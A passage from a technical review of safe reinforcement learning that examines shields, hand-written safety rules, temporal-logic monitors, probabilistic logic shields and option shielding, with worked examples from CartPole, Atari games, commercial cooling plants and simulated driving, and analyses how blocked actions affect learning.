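Politowicz and colleagues claim "guaranteed correctness" for their shield. They argue that it blocks every listed action and that the list contains every unsafe one. The shield's code can ensure that listed actions are blocked, but the list was missing unsafe actions in their own experiments, where they deliberately left the rules incomplete to show that the agent could learn the rest.

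The CartPole rule does not include the cart's position, so when the pole is upright and the cart is about to leave the track, it permits another push towards the end. The episode then ends with the lowest reward, which makes the push unsafe under the paper's assumption.

The rule also fails to keep the pole up. Suppose the pole starts upright and at rest, and the agent pushes left five times. The rule permits this because the pole leans less than 3 degrees before each push. By Gym's equations of motion, the pole then leans 3.4 degrees to the right and is falling fast. The shield forces the agent to push right, and the pole stops at about 9 degrees and starts to come back. The agent keeps pushing right, which the rule permits because the pole is no longer falling outwards. The pole swings through the upright position at about 120 degrees per second. When the rule next applies, the pole leans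 4 degrees to the left, and although the shield reverses the push at once, the pole passes 12 degrees three steps later. The agent never breaks the rule during the whole sequence, which lasts 24 steps, or just under half a second.

The rule is closed because it never forbids both pushes. But it is not sound, so this shield does not give even the single step of protection that Politowicz and colleagues say a shield can guarantee.

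The backup policy for lane keeping has a similar gap. It reverses the direction of the agent's steering but keeps the size, so if the agent steers slightly towards the edge of the road, the shield steers slightly away from it. A car already drifting quickly off the road needs a stronger correction.

Politowicz and colleagues argue that the agent learns to avoid unlisted dangers by generalising from its failures. Their results support this for the finished policy, but the agent has to fail in order to learn it, and they concede that its behaviour was not perfect at the start of training. They also analyse only environments in which every action has one certain outcome. An expert who uses the method can rely on the agent never executing a listed action and can expect it to learn faster, but protection from harm during training depends on how complete the list is.

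### Rules in earlier work

Two earlier papers also gave agents hand-written safety rules, one to override the agent's choices and the other to change its reward. Nikonova, Xue and Renz (2022), in *Don't do it*, built on epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but with a small probability $\epsilon$ takes a random one. Their rules describe where objects are relative to the agent. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, one rule says that if a car is close and directly above the agent, the agent must not move up. The weaker version of the method restricts only the random actions. The stronger version also checks the actions the agent chooses by Q-value and replaces forbidden ones with a random safe action.

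Both versions reduced deaths during training in all five games tested and raised the highest score reached. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best score rose from 2,780 without rules to 3,558 with the weaker version and 3,820 with the stronger. Nikonova and colleagues chose games in which staying alive is necessary for a good score, which made the rules unusually likely to help. In a further test, a penalty for collisions did no better than using neither rules nor a penalty.

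Deaths still occurred, and in some games they fell only a little. The rules cover only dangers one step ahead, but in Ms. Pac-Man the agent may have to act several steps earlier to avoid being trapped by ghosts. When no safe action remains, the method picks an action at random. Nikonova and colleagues suggest that eliminating unsafe actions completely may require an environment model.

Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023), in *System III*, wrote their constraints in first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects of a kind. A typical constraint requires the agent to keep at least a distance $l$ from every hazard:

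$$\varphi(s) = \text{for every hazard } h:\ \lVert s - h \rVert \ge l.$$

Since the constraint describes states, System III trains a neural network, which serves as an environment model, to predict the next state. It adds 1 to the reward whenever the predicted state satisfies the constraint. This encourages safe actions but doesn't block unsafe ones. If the prediction is wrong, the agent can earn the bonus for an action that breaks the constraint.

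In Barez and colleagues' tests with simulated robots, System III satisfied the constraints 95% of the time and earned a return of 0.75, on a scale where the best unconstrained method earned 1. TRPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, satisfied them 42% of the time and earned 1.0. A version of TRPO with an adjustable penalty did worse than System III on both measures, at 83% and 0.61. But if the 95% refers to time steps, a robot using System III would still violate a constraint about 50 times in 1,000 steps, which a hard guarantee would not allow.

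### Rules with memory

Some rules depend on what has happened before. Suppose a hospital robot must not enter ward B until it has visited disinfection station A. When the robot is in the corridor outside the ward, whether it may enter depends on whether it has visited A. The robot's location alone is not a full Markov state because it doesn't record whether the robot has made that visit.

A monitor supplies the missing information. It is an automaton, a machine that switches between a few internal states according to what the robot does. In linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, the rule is $\neg B \;\mathsf{W}\; A$, meaning "not B unless A has come first". The monitor for this rule has three states.

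| Monitor state | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Cleared | Violated | Waiting |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The designer adds the monitor's state $q$ to the robot's state $s$, and the agent learns $Q((s,q),a)$ instead of $Q(s,a)$. The shield can then use a rule without memory that forbids any move into B while $q$ is "waiting". For the same reason, the hot-water tank's state includes the time since the valve last moved.

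The monitor only records where the robot has been and doesn't predict anything. The shield needs slightly more information, namely which moves lead into B, and a floor plan can provide it. The main drawback is a larger state space. On a map with 100 cells, the rule about A and B doubles the number of states to 200, not counting states in which the robot has already broken the rule. If the robot must visit ten stations in any order before entering the ward, the monitor has to record which stations the robot has visited. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities, so the agent has 102,400 states to learn about.

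A monitor can also shape the reward. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Omi, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2024) tests monitors in a grid world modelled on Minecraft. One rule makes lava unsafe until the agent has collected wood and taken it to a workbench, where it could build a bridge. The monitor follows the labels the agent observes, which may be uncertain. The agent can still walk into the lava, but it receives a penalty when the monitor reaches a state that marks the rule as violated.

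The agent began with simple rules such as "never fall into lava" and moved on to rules with exceptions, carrying over part of what it had learned. Over ten runs, it earned about as much reward as an ordinary agent, with far fewer violations. An agent given only the most complicated rule from the start earned less and committed more violations. Omi and colleagues did not eliminate violations, and a shield could not have guaranteed that in this world either. Each move has a 5% chance of going in a random direction, so an agent next to lava can slip into it whatever it tries to do.

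### Limits on actions and temperatures in commercial cooling

The best-documented industrial case used limits on both actions and their consequences. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane used an agent to run the water-cooling plants of two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the agent read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the target temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps to run. Its reward was minus the energy used. The team had no accurate simulator, so the agent learned from the plants' data.

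Experts from Trane and the facility managers supplied 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations such as water temperature. A constraint on an action might be that a chiller's target temperature may not exceed 42°F. The agent generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 limits and chose only among those. With this method, called masking, Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the agent never recommended a setting outside the limits, because checking a setting requires no prediction.

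A constraint on an observation might say that the water must stay at or below 45°F. Whether an action meets it depends on what happens afterwards, including the weather and the number of people in the building. The agent therefore used ten neural networks to predict the highest temperature over the next 15 minutes, and kept an action only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ measures how much the networks disagree, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ was 1. With a limit of 45°F, the agent would keep an action with a predicted maximum of 44°F and a disagreement of 0.6, but reject one with the same prediction and a disagreement of 1.5. Luo and colleagues do not guarantee these constraints. In the live tests the agent satisfied them most of the time, about as often as the plant's existing rule-based controller.

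The networks predict a maximum temperature, not the next state, so they resemble a safety critic more than an environment model. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper on hotel cooling, nevertheless lists the system as using a learned simulator. At first the networks failed to learn what actions do. The old controller had chosen nearly the same settings all the time, so the networks could predict well from the measurements alone, without using the actions. A filter built on such predictions accepts either every action or none. The team fixed this by selecting the inputs by hand, testing the networks against relationships that experts knew to hold, and training only on data the agent had gathered itself.

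Limiting an action does not guarantee that the resulting temperature stays within its intended limit. At one point a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so a chiller set to 45°F delivered water at 43°F. The agent learned to set it to 47°F. If the expert had capped the setting at 45°F to enforce the water limit, the plant would have wasted energy. If the sensor had instead read 2°F too low, the water would have reached 47°F even with the setting within the cap.

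Luo and colleagues report that a facility manager could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but struggled to list every constraint in advance. Some constraints conflicted, and occasionally no permitted action remained. The agent then handed control back to the rule-based controller, and a person had to flip a switch before the agent could resume. The engineers also sometimes noticed the rule-based controller taking actions that the agent's constraints forbade, and they relaxed the constraints.

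One rule that depends on past actions caused particular trouble. It forbids chillers from switching on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, the agent has to predict whether the others can supply enough cooling for the next 24 steps. The rule protects the chillers but makes it easier to enter a state from which the plant cannot avoid overheating, much as the three-second rule does for the tank. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used hand-written rules instead of the agent to choose the number of chillers.

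In three-month trials that switched between the agent and the rule-based controller, the agent used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less at the other site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts these savings but describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a lasting deployment.

Later cooling systems handle the two kinds of limit differently. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) has experts rank the constraints by importance and penalises the agent heavily until it meets each one in turn, without blocking any action. For data centres, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) projects each action onto the permitted set and also tests policies against temperature and power limits in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the facility. Because the twin is an environment model, this design can check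 the consequences of actions but is no longer model-free.

The hotel controller of Ali and colleagues sets the valves that admit chilled water to the cooling units. A fixed rule keeps each valve between 0 and 100% open and lets it move by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. If a valve is 30% open and the agent's command is 80%, the valve moves only to 40%. No learned component can change this rule. Since the second version, the agent has learned from recorded data without a simulator. The rule does not limit room temperature, which is handled only by a penalty in the reward that reaches its maximum when a room is 2°C off target. Opening a closed valve fully takes at least 50 minutes, so a room that heats up quickly can become too warm even though the valve stays within its limits. It is still unknown how often this would happen. The first version has run on 104 units since September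 2026, but only in shadow mode, which records the agent's commands without carrying them out.

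## Rules over uncertain facts: probabilistic logic shields

The hand-written rules in the previous section give yes-or-no results and need equally definite facts as input, which cameras rarely provide. A neural network that processes a car's camera image may estimate a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead. A yes-or-no shield has to round this to "obstacle" and then treats it the same as an estimate of 0.99. Rounding down is more dangerous, because a 40% chance of fire becomes "no fire" and the agent may walk into it. Danger can also be a matter of degree, since accelerating towards an obstacle often but not always causes a crash.

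In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023) calculate directly with the probabilities of uncertain facts. Their shield makes an action less likely the riskier it is, rather than blocking risky actions outright.

### The three parts of the program

The shield is a short program in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts and if-then rules can have probabilities. It has three parts:

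- the agent's policy, as a list of actions with their current probabilities;
- facts about the state that matter for safety, such as "obstacle in front", with probabilities from a neural network that processes the image;
- the expert's clauses, which connect facts and actions to harm.

The paper's running example is a car approaching a red light with another vehicle to its right. The sensors give a probability of 0.8 for an obstacle in front, 0.2 for one on the left and 0.5 for one on the right. AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), a summary by the paper's first author, lists all the crash rules:

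| Where the obstacle is | What the car does | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| In front | Accelerates | 0.9 |
| On the left | Turns left | 0.4 |
| On the right | Turns right | 0.4 |

The expert writes the first rule as `0.9::crash :- obs_front, accelerate`, where the symbol `:-` stands for "if". A further clause defines "safe" as the absence of a crash. To find the probability that an action is safe, ProbLog considers every combination of true and false facts, multiplies the probabilities within each combination, and adds up the combinations in which no crash occurs. For accelerating, this comes to

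$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{accelerate}) = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.28.$$

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the facts are independent. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) points out that languages of this kind cannot represent many dependencies exactly unless the programmer adds extra facts. Assuming independence causes no error in the driving example, because each action's safety depends on only one obstacle, but it can when a rule combines several facts. In a racing game that Yang and colleagues also use, accelerating is unsafe if there is grass on exactly one side of the car. Suppose the image shows a bend, but the network cannot determine its direction and assigns a probability of 0.5 to grass on the left and 0.5 to grass on the right. Whichever way the road bends, there is grass on exactly one side, so accelerating is certainly unsafe,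 but the program treats the two facts as independent and calculates the risk as 0.5.

### Reweighting the policy

The shield multiplies each action's probability by its safety and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}, \qquad P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_a P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

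The denominator is the chance that an action drawn from the original policy is safe. For the car it is $0.1 + 0.14 + 0.1 + 0.092 + 0.16 = 0.592$.

| Action | Original probability | Safety | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.27 |

Turning right is not entirely safe, but it becomes more likely because its safety of 0.8 is above the policy's average of 0.592. If every action is either completely safe or completely unsafe, the formula becomes the masking formula.

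Reweighting never lowers the chance that the next action is safe. To prove this, let $X$ be the safety of an action drawn from the original policy, so that $P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \mathbb{E}[X]$. The new policy's safety is then

$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_a \pi^+(a \mid s)\,P(\text{safe} \mid s,a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{\mathbb{E}[X]} = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\mathbb{E}[X]}.$$

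A variance is never negative, so the new policy is at least as safe as the old one. For the car, safety rises from 0.592 to 0.763. The formula is undefined when every available action is certain to cause harm, so the expert has to provide another response for that case.

The car still has a 24% chance of crashing at the next step. A mask that forbade accelerating and kept the relative probabilities of the other actions would reduce this to about 10%, and always braking would reduce it to zero. The reweighted policy is less safe than either alternative, but it lets the agent keep trying actions that may turn out to be worth the risk.

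The gain depends on the variance, so the shield works well only while the agent has not settled on one action. Suppose training has left the agent accelerating with probability 0.99 and braking with probability 0.01. After reweighting, it still accelerates about 97% of the time. If it always accelerated before reweighting, the shield would change nothing. *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) states that a shielded policy is strictly safer whenever the original violates the rules, but this holds only if the original policy gives some probability to actions that differ in safety.

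The proof also covers only one step, and making that step safer can make the whole run more dangerous. Suppose a car can squeeze past a parked van, which is safe with probability 0.9 and leads to an empty road, or drive straight on, which is safe now but leads to a certain crash two steps later. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability avoids a crash with probability 0.45. Because the shield considers only the immediate safety of each action, 0.9 and 1, it raises the probability of driving straight on from 0.5 to 0.526, and the chance of avoiding a crash falls from 0.45 to 0.426.

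### The 2023 experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the shield in three simple games. In Stars, an agent must collect stars on a 15-by-15 grid without stepping into fire. Pacman replaces the fires with moving ghosts. In Car Racing, a car must follow a track without driving onto the grass. Each game had an easier and a harder version, and each agent trained for 600,000 steps in five separate runs.

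All agents learned with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. One had no shield, one had a rejection shield, which keeps drawing actions until it finds one the rules permit, and one had the probabilistic logic shield. The two shields used the same rules and sensors. In half of the tests the sensors were perfect, and in the other half they were neural networks that were more than 99% accurate. The rejection shield had to round the networks' readings to 0 or 1. The table gives the number of violations during training on a scale from 0 to 1.

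| Task | No shield | Rejection, perfect sensors | Logic, perfect sensors | Rejection, noisy sensors | Logic, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, agent may slip | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
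| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report that with perfect sensors, their agent had 50.2% fewer violations than the agent with no shield and 25.7% fewer than the one with a rejection shield. With noisy sensors, the reductions were 51.3% and 24.5%. These percentages seem to be differences in points on the 0-to-1 scale, because the paper's percentages for reward mostly match such differences. The table gives slightly smaller gaps with perfect sensors, of 44 and 24 points, which are proportional reductions of 57% and 41%. Average reward was about the same as without a shield or slightly higher.

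The scale makes it hard to see how many accidents remained. In Pacman with one ghost, a score of 1 stands for 7,000 violations, so the agent with the logic shield was caught about 4,500 times. Violations came close to zero only in the first version of Stars, where fires don't move and the agent always moves in the direction it intends, so a rule about neighbouring cells is enough. In the second version, the agent slips sideways in one move out of ten, and the program has no clause to account for this.

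The experiments support the logic shield, which averaged 41% fewer violations than the rejection shield with both noisy and perfect sensors. The logic shield was meant to handle noisy readings better, but this is not the main reason for its advantage, which would otherwise shrink when the sensors are perfect. The noisy sensors were right more than 99% of the time, so there may have been too little noise to matter.

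In Car Racing with perfect sensors, both shields block the same actions, so every violation followed an action that the rules permit. The rules always allow coasting and braking and contain nothing about speed, so a fast car can coast off the track in a bend without breaking them. Yang and colleagues also attribute these violations to the car's inertia, which the sensors do not measure.

If the two shields block the same actions, the difference must come from training. With the rejection shield, the learner updates its policy as if the shield were not there, whereas Yang and colleagues train the reweighted policy directly. They also add a penalty of $-\alpha \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$-type form to the learning objective, that is, a loss

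$$L = -\alpha \log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s),$$

which is zero for a completely safe policy. The weight $\alpha$ needs care. In the first version of Stars with noisy sensors, raising it from 1 to 5 cut the reward score from 0.74 to 0.17 and raised violations from 0.01 to 0.50. The published results use the values of $\alpha$ that gave the fewest violations in each task, which favours the method somewhat.

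In Car Racing with perfect sensors, the reweighted policy never takes an action that the rules forbid, so by the paper's formula the loss is always zero and should have no effect on training. Yet on the smoother track, the violation score was 0.21 with the loss and 0.58 without it. Either the results vary widely between runs or the code computes the loss differently from the formula.

Two later projects used the method in other games. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Debot, Venturato and colleagues (2025) released software that lets experts write such programs for MiniHack, a dungeon game. According to the project's web page, *NeSy MiniHack*, the shielded agent learned faster and died much less often, but the page includes no numbers.

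Chatterji and Acar applied the shields to games with several agents, where "safe" can mean any behaviour the rule writer wants. In one game, two agents earn a large reward for hunting a stag together and a penalty for attacking it alone. With a program whose rules called for cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, the average reward was 80 per run, compared with 16 for agents without a shield. With a program that called for cooperation everywhere, it was 393. The agents' average safety scores under the two programs were nearly the same, at 0.96 and 0.95. Since each program's safety score is based on its own rules, a high score is little evidence that the rules are good.

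### The dynamics inside the clauses

Yang and colleagues call their method "model-based", but say one of its advantages is that it does not require knowledge of the full Markov decision process. In the published version of the paper, they explain that the environment model is unknown and that the program is a "safety model", which represents safety-relevant dynamics but cannot predict the next state. They add that the relation between this safety model and the underlying process needs further investigation.

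The driving program fits this description because it goes directly from obstacles and actions to the probability of a crash, without calculating where the car will be. But the number 0.9 summarises how fast the car accelerates, how far away the obstacle usually is and how other drivers react. The expert has to know or guess this number. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that shields can violate safety when they rely on single estimates of transition probabilities learned from data, and an expert's estimate can be wrong too.

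The Pacman program also specifies that the action "left" moves the agent one cell to the left, and that a ghost can move to any neighbouring cell. From these rules, the program derives the agent's position after one step and every cell a ghost could reach within two steps. The program is therefore a small environment model, although the learner itself remains model-free. This model covers only positions and assigns no probabilities to the ghosts' moves.

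These extra clauses let the shield account for events further in the future, but the computation required rises steeply. Before training, ProbLog turns the program into a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications that it can reuse in every state. Yang and colleagues measured how the circuit grows in Pacman.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Time per evaluation (seconds) | Violations |
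|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | not tested |

Looking two or three steps ahead made the agent safer and slightly raised its reward. At four steps, a single evaluation took almost half a minute, which was too slow for training.

*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extends the horizon differently, by replacing the one-step safety of an action with the probability that a backup policy can avoid harm for a fixed number of steps afterwards. Estimating this probability requires a model of the dynamics, a requirement that the logic shield was meant to relax.

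### Probabilistic Option Shielding

To look further ahead without a model, Ascari and colleagues propose Probabilistic Option Shielding, which applies the reweighting formula to options instead of single actions. An option is a behaviour that lasts several steps, such as driving to the next junction on the left. It consists of a rule for where it can start, a policy to follow and a probability $\beta_o(s)$ of ending when the agent is in state $s$. The agent chooses an option, follows it until it ends, then chooses another.

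An option's safety is the probability that every action in it is safe. If the per-step risks are independent given the route taken, this is the product of the one-step safeties, averaged over everything that might happen along the way. It can also be written as a recursion:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}_{a,\,s'}\Big[P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s') + (1-\beta_o(s'))\,P(\text{safe} \mid s',o)\big)\Big].$$

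The current action must be safe, and then either the option ends or the rest of it must be safe as well. Calculating the average exactly would require the transition probabilities. Ascari and colleagues instead train a safety critic $\hat P$ by temporal-difference learning, the same principle as in Q-learning. After each step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, the agent computes a target from the logic program's one-step safety and the critic's estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate towards it:

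$$y_t = P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\,\big[\beta_o(s_{t+1}) + (1-\beta_o(s_{t+1}))\,\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s_{t+1},o)\big],$$

$$\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,o) + \alpha\,y_t.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose an option takes the agent four cells up a street, and a pedestrian stands in the last of them. The first three moves have a one-step safety of 1 and the fourth has 0, so a one-step shield detects no danger at the start of the street. All estimates begin at 0.5, and $\alpha = 1$. On the first attempt, only the estimate for the cell next to the pedestrian drops to zero. Each later attempt sets the estimate for the preceding cell to zero as well, and the fourth attempt does so for the starting cell. From then on, the shield gives the option a probability of zero at the start of the street.

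Ascari and colleagues prove that the recursion has exactly one solution if no option can last longer than some number of steps $N$. Applying the recursion to all states at once, with the averages computed exactly, reaches this solution after at most $N$ rounds. This holds for any initial estimates, because they matter only while the option is still running, and it must end within $N$ steps.

In this example, the critic learns about the danger from the expert's rule, because the target is zero as soon as the program rates the move as unsafe, whatever happens next. In principle, a supervisor could stop the agent just before the fourth move and the critic would learn the same thing. In the experiments, however, the agent made such moves, and they counted as violations.

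The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had to reach a fixed goal, and each of its four actions took it to the next junction in one direction. In half of the runs it was school time, and pedestrians blocked the shortest route. The Large Map, with 43 by 43 cells, also had a military zone that the agent must never enter, so the best safe route was a long detour. The Stochastic Map was smaller, but at each step the agent had a 30% chance of being forced to repeat its previous action. Each method trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over 10 training runs with different random seeds.

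On the Large Map, an agent with a critic that learned during training had 87% fewer violations than an agent that used the same options without a shield, and 83% fewer than one that used an adjustable penalty. These were the only other methods that reliably reached the goal. The one-step logic shield also had few violations, but its agent never learned the task. In a preliminary test, the agent with the adjustable penalty had about 770 violations, so an 83% reduction would leave roughly 130.

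Both kinds of logic shield solved the Stochastic Map, so their violations can be compared directly. Option shielding had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when the critic learned during training, and 98% fewer when Ascari and colleagues trained the critic beforehand. The one-step program always rates stopping as safe and has no clause for cases where the agent keeps moving anyway. The critic's estimates include these forced moves because they average over what happened.

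Training the critic in advance also brought violations on the Large Map close to zero. This result is of limited use for a real vehicle, because the critic needs data from agents carrying out the options, and some of those options lead to collisions with pedestrians. A simulator could provide the data, but only if it behaved like real streets.

The method also ran faster than the one-step shield. On a laptop, 100,000 steps on the Large Map took 104 seconds with a critic trained in advance, 156 seconds with a critic that learned during the run, and 182 seconds with the one-step shield.

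Ascari and colleagues obtain these results by assuming that the expert's rules are correct and the sensors are free of noise, although uncertain sensors were the original reason for putting probabilities into the rules. Noise would also make it less realistic to assume that risks at different steps are independent. Suppose a smudge on the lens makes the network report a pedestrian ahead with probability 0.1 at each of five steps. Multiplying the probabilities of safety gives $0.9^5$, or 0.59, but if all five readings concern the same possible pedestrian, the true probability is 0.9. The agent would then avoid a fairly safe street. Ascari and colleagues also assume that the options are given in advance, and leave learning them safely to future work.

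The critic estimates safety only up to the end of the current option. An option that ends with a car at a junction at high speed can therefore have a safety of 1 even if the car can no longer stop for a hazard beyond it. Small risks also add up across options, as they do across actions.

Limiting the total risk of a run is hard even with a complete model. Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always keep the total risk within a given limit and also leave every acceptable policy alone. In their example, chance sends the agent to one of two states with equal probability, each state offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the total risk may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in harm. When the agent is about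 to take the fatal action, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other state. Allowing the action in both states therefore lets some agents exceed the limit, while blocking it in either state interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

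## How an agent learns when its actions are blocked

When a shield replaces an action, the learner has to credit the reward to either the action the agent proposed or the one the shield executed. This choice affects what the agent learns, how well it performs and how it behaves if someone later removes the shield.

### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the hot-water tank holds 95 litres, so the rule forbids opening the valve. The agent values opening the valve at $-10$ and closing it at $-20$, so it proposes to open it. The shield closes the valve instead, the heater uses 2 units of energy, and the tank reaches a state worth $-15$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the outcome is worth $-2 + 0.9 \times (-15) = -15.5$. Q-learning with $\alpha = 0.1$ then moves one of the two estimates a tenth of the way towards this value.

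| | Start | Proposed action credited, one step | Executed action credited, one step | Proposed, long run | Executed, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | $-10$ | $-10.55$ | $-10$ | $-15.5$ | $-10$ |
| Close | $-20$ | $-20$ | $-19.55$ | $-15.5$ | $-15.5$ |

If the learner updates its estimate for the proposed action, and the agent sometimes proposes closing the valve, the estimates for opening and closing both end at $-15.5$. This is correct while the shield is on, because the valve closes whichever action the agent proposes. If the learner updates its estimate for the executed action instead, the estimate for closing becomes correct but the one for opening never changes. The agent keeps proposing to open the valve, and the shield closes it each time.

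The outdated estimate can also distort the values of earlier states. Suppose an action uses 2 units of energy and brings the tank to 95 litres. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, so it calculates this action's value as $-2 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -11$ instead of $-15.95$. A learner that credits executed actions should therefore take the maximum over permitted actions only.

When an agent's proposed action is blocked and another is executed instead, Politowicz and colleagues credit the outcome to the executed action. They also tested a precomputed shield that credits the proposed action, and they partly blame its failures on this. With that shield, the pole soon fell in the CartPole test run, and the agent never solved FlappyBird. In lane keeping, the agent learned a safe policy but often let momentum carry the car close to the edge of the road, which they attribute to the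 agent using the shield as a "crutch".

They never compared the two ways of assigning credit with the same shield, so their experiments cannot confirm this diagnosis. They also blame the CartPole failure on their incomplete safety definition. In the tank example, crediting the proposed action leads to correct values, although the agent has to learn separately that two proposals have the same effect. This could slow learning, but it does not explain why an agent would settle on a bad policy.

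Sources disagree on whether an agent should learn from the action it proposed or the one executed in its place. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends learning from the executed action. *RECREG* (2026), which describes a shield that improves during training, warns that such a shield may at first let through an unsafe action that earns a high reward, and that the agent may then get stuck proposing it. An earlier method, Recovery RL, addresses this by treating the proposed action as the executed one, so the agent keeps updating its estimate of that action's value after the shield begins to block it.

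Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) compared the options directly in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, with ten random seeds for each set-up. Their shields relied on knowledge of the dynamics, but the learners, PPO and SAC, were model-free. PPO updates its policy using actions that the policy has just chosen, while SAC can also learn from stored actions that came from elsewhere. The table shows the average return on the pendulum, out of a maximum of 1,000, when the trained agents ran without the shield.

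| Credit goes to | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 983 | 988 |
| Proposed action, with a penalty for each intervention | 984 | 988 |
| Executed action | 985 | 307 |

PPO also failed at docking in two dimensions when it learned from executed actions, never docking even with the shield on. With the same type of shield, PPO agents that learned from the actions they proposed succeeded in at least 85% of runs. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the shield's interventions kept the agents that learned from executed actions from exploring. Another possible cause lies in the policy gradient.

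### The mismatch in the policy gradient

A policy-gradient learner assumes that the policy it is updating chose the actions it learns from. A rejecting shield breaks this assumption, because the learner updates $\pi$ while the executed actions follow the masked policy $\pi^+$. Yang and colleagues write the usual update as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

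where $\Psi_t$ is an estimate of the return. The samples come from $\pi^+$, but the gradient is that of $\pi$.

The cart from the earlier sections shows what can go wrong. At a distance of 8 and a speed of 3, the rule forbids accelerating. Suppose the run ends after this choice, with a return of $-10$ for coasting and $-20$ for braking. The policy gives each action a weight $\theta_a$ and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_a}$. The last two columns show the average change in each weight, before multiplying by the step size.

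| Action | Probability under $\pi$ | Probability under $\pi^+$ | Return | Update using $\pi$ | Update using $\pi^+$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0 | none | $+7.0$ | $0$ |
| Coast | 0.3 | 0.6 | $-10$ | $-1.8$ | $+2.4$ |
| Brake | 0.2 | 0.4 | $-20$ | $-5.2$ | $-2.4$ |

The update using $\pi$ lowers the weights of both permitted actions because both have negative returns. This makes accelerating more likely, although the agent has never accelerated. After many small updates, the policy proposes accelerating almost every time. Of the permitted actions it proposes, only two thirds are coasting, because at that ratio the updates lower the weights of coasting ($\tfrac{2}{3} \times 10$) and braking ($\tfrac{1}{3} \times 20$) equally. The average return is $-13.3$, while an agent that always coasted would get $-10$.

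Let $Z$ be the total probability that $\pi$ gives to permitted actions. For a permitted action, $\log \pi = \log \pi^+ + \log Z$, so the error in each state is an extra term in the update, equal to the average of $\Psi$ times $\nabla_\theta \log Z$. When returns are negative on average, this term pushes the policy towards forbidden actions. The term vanishes if the learner first subtracts the average return of the shielded agent. PPO normally subtracts an estimate of this average, so the damage in practice depends on how accurate the estimate is. This correction does not help when the substitute action comes from a separate backup policy, as it did in many of Hamilton and colleagues' tests, because the executed action is then not a sample from $\pi^+$ either.

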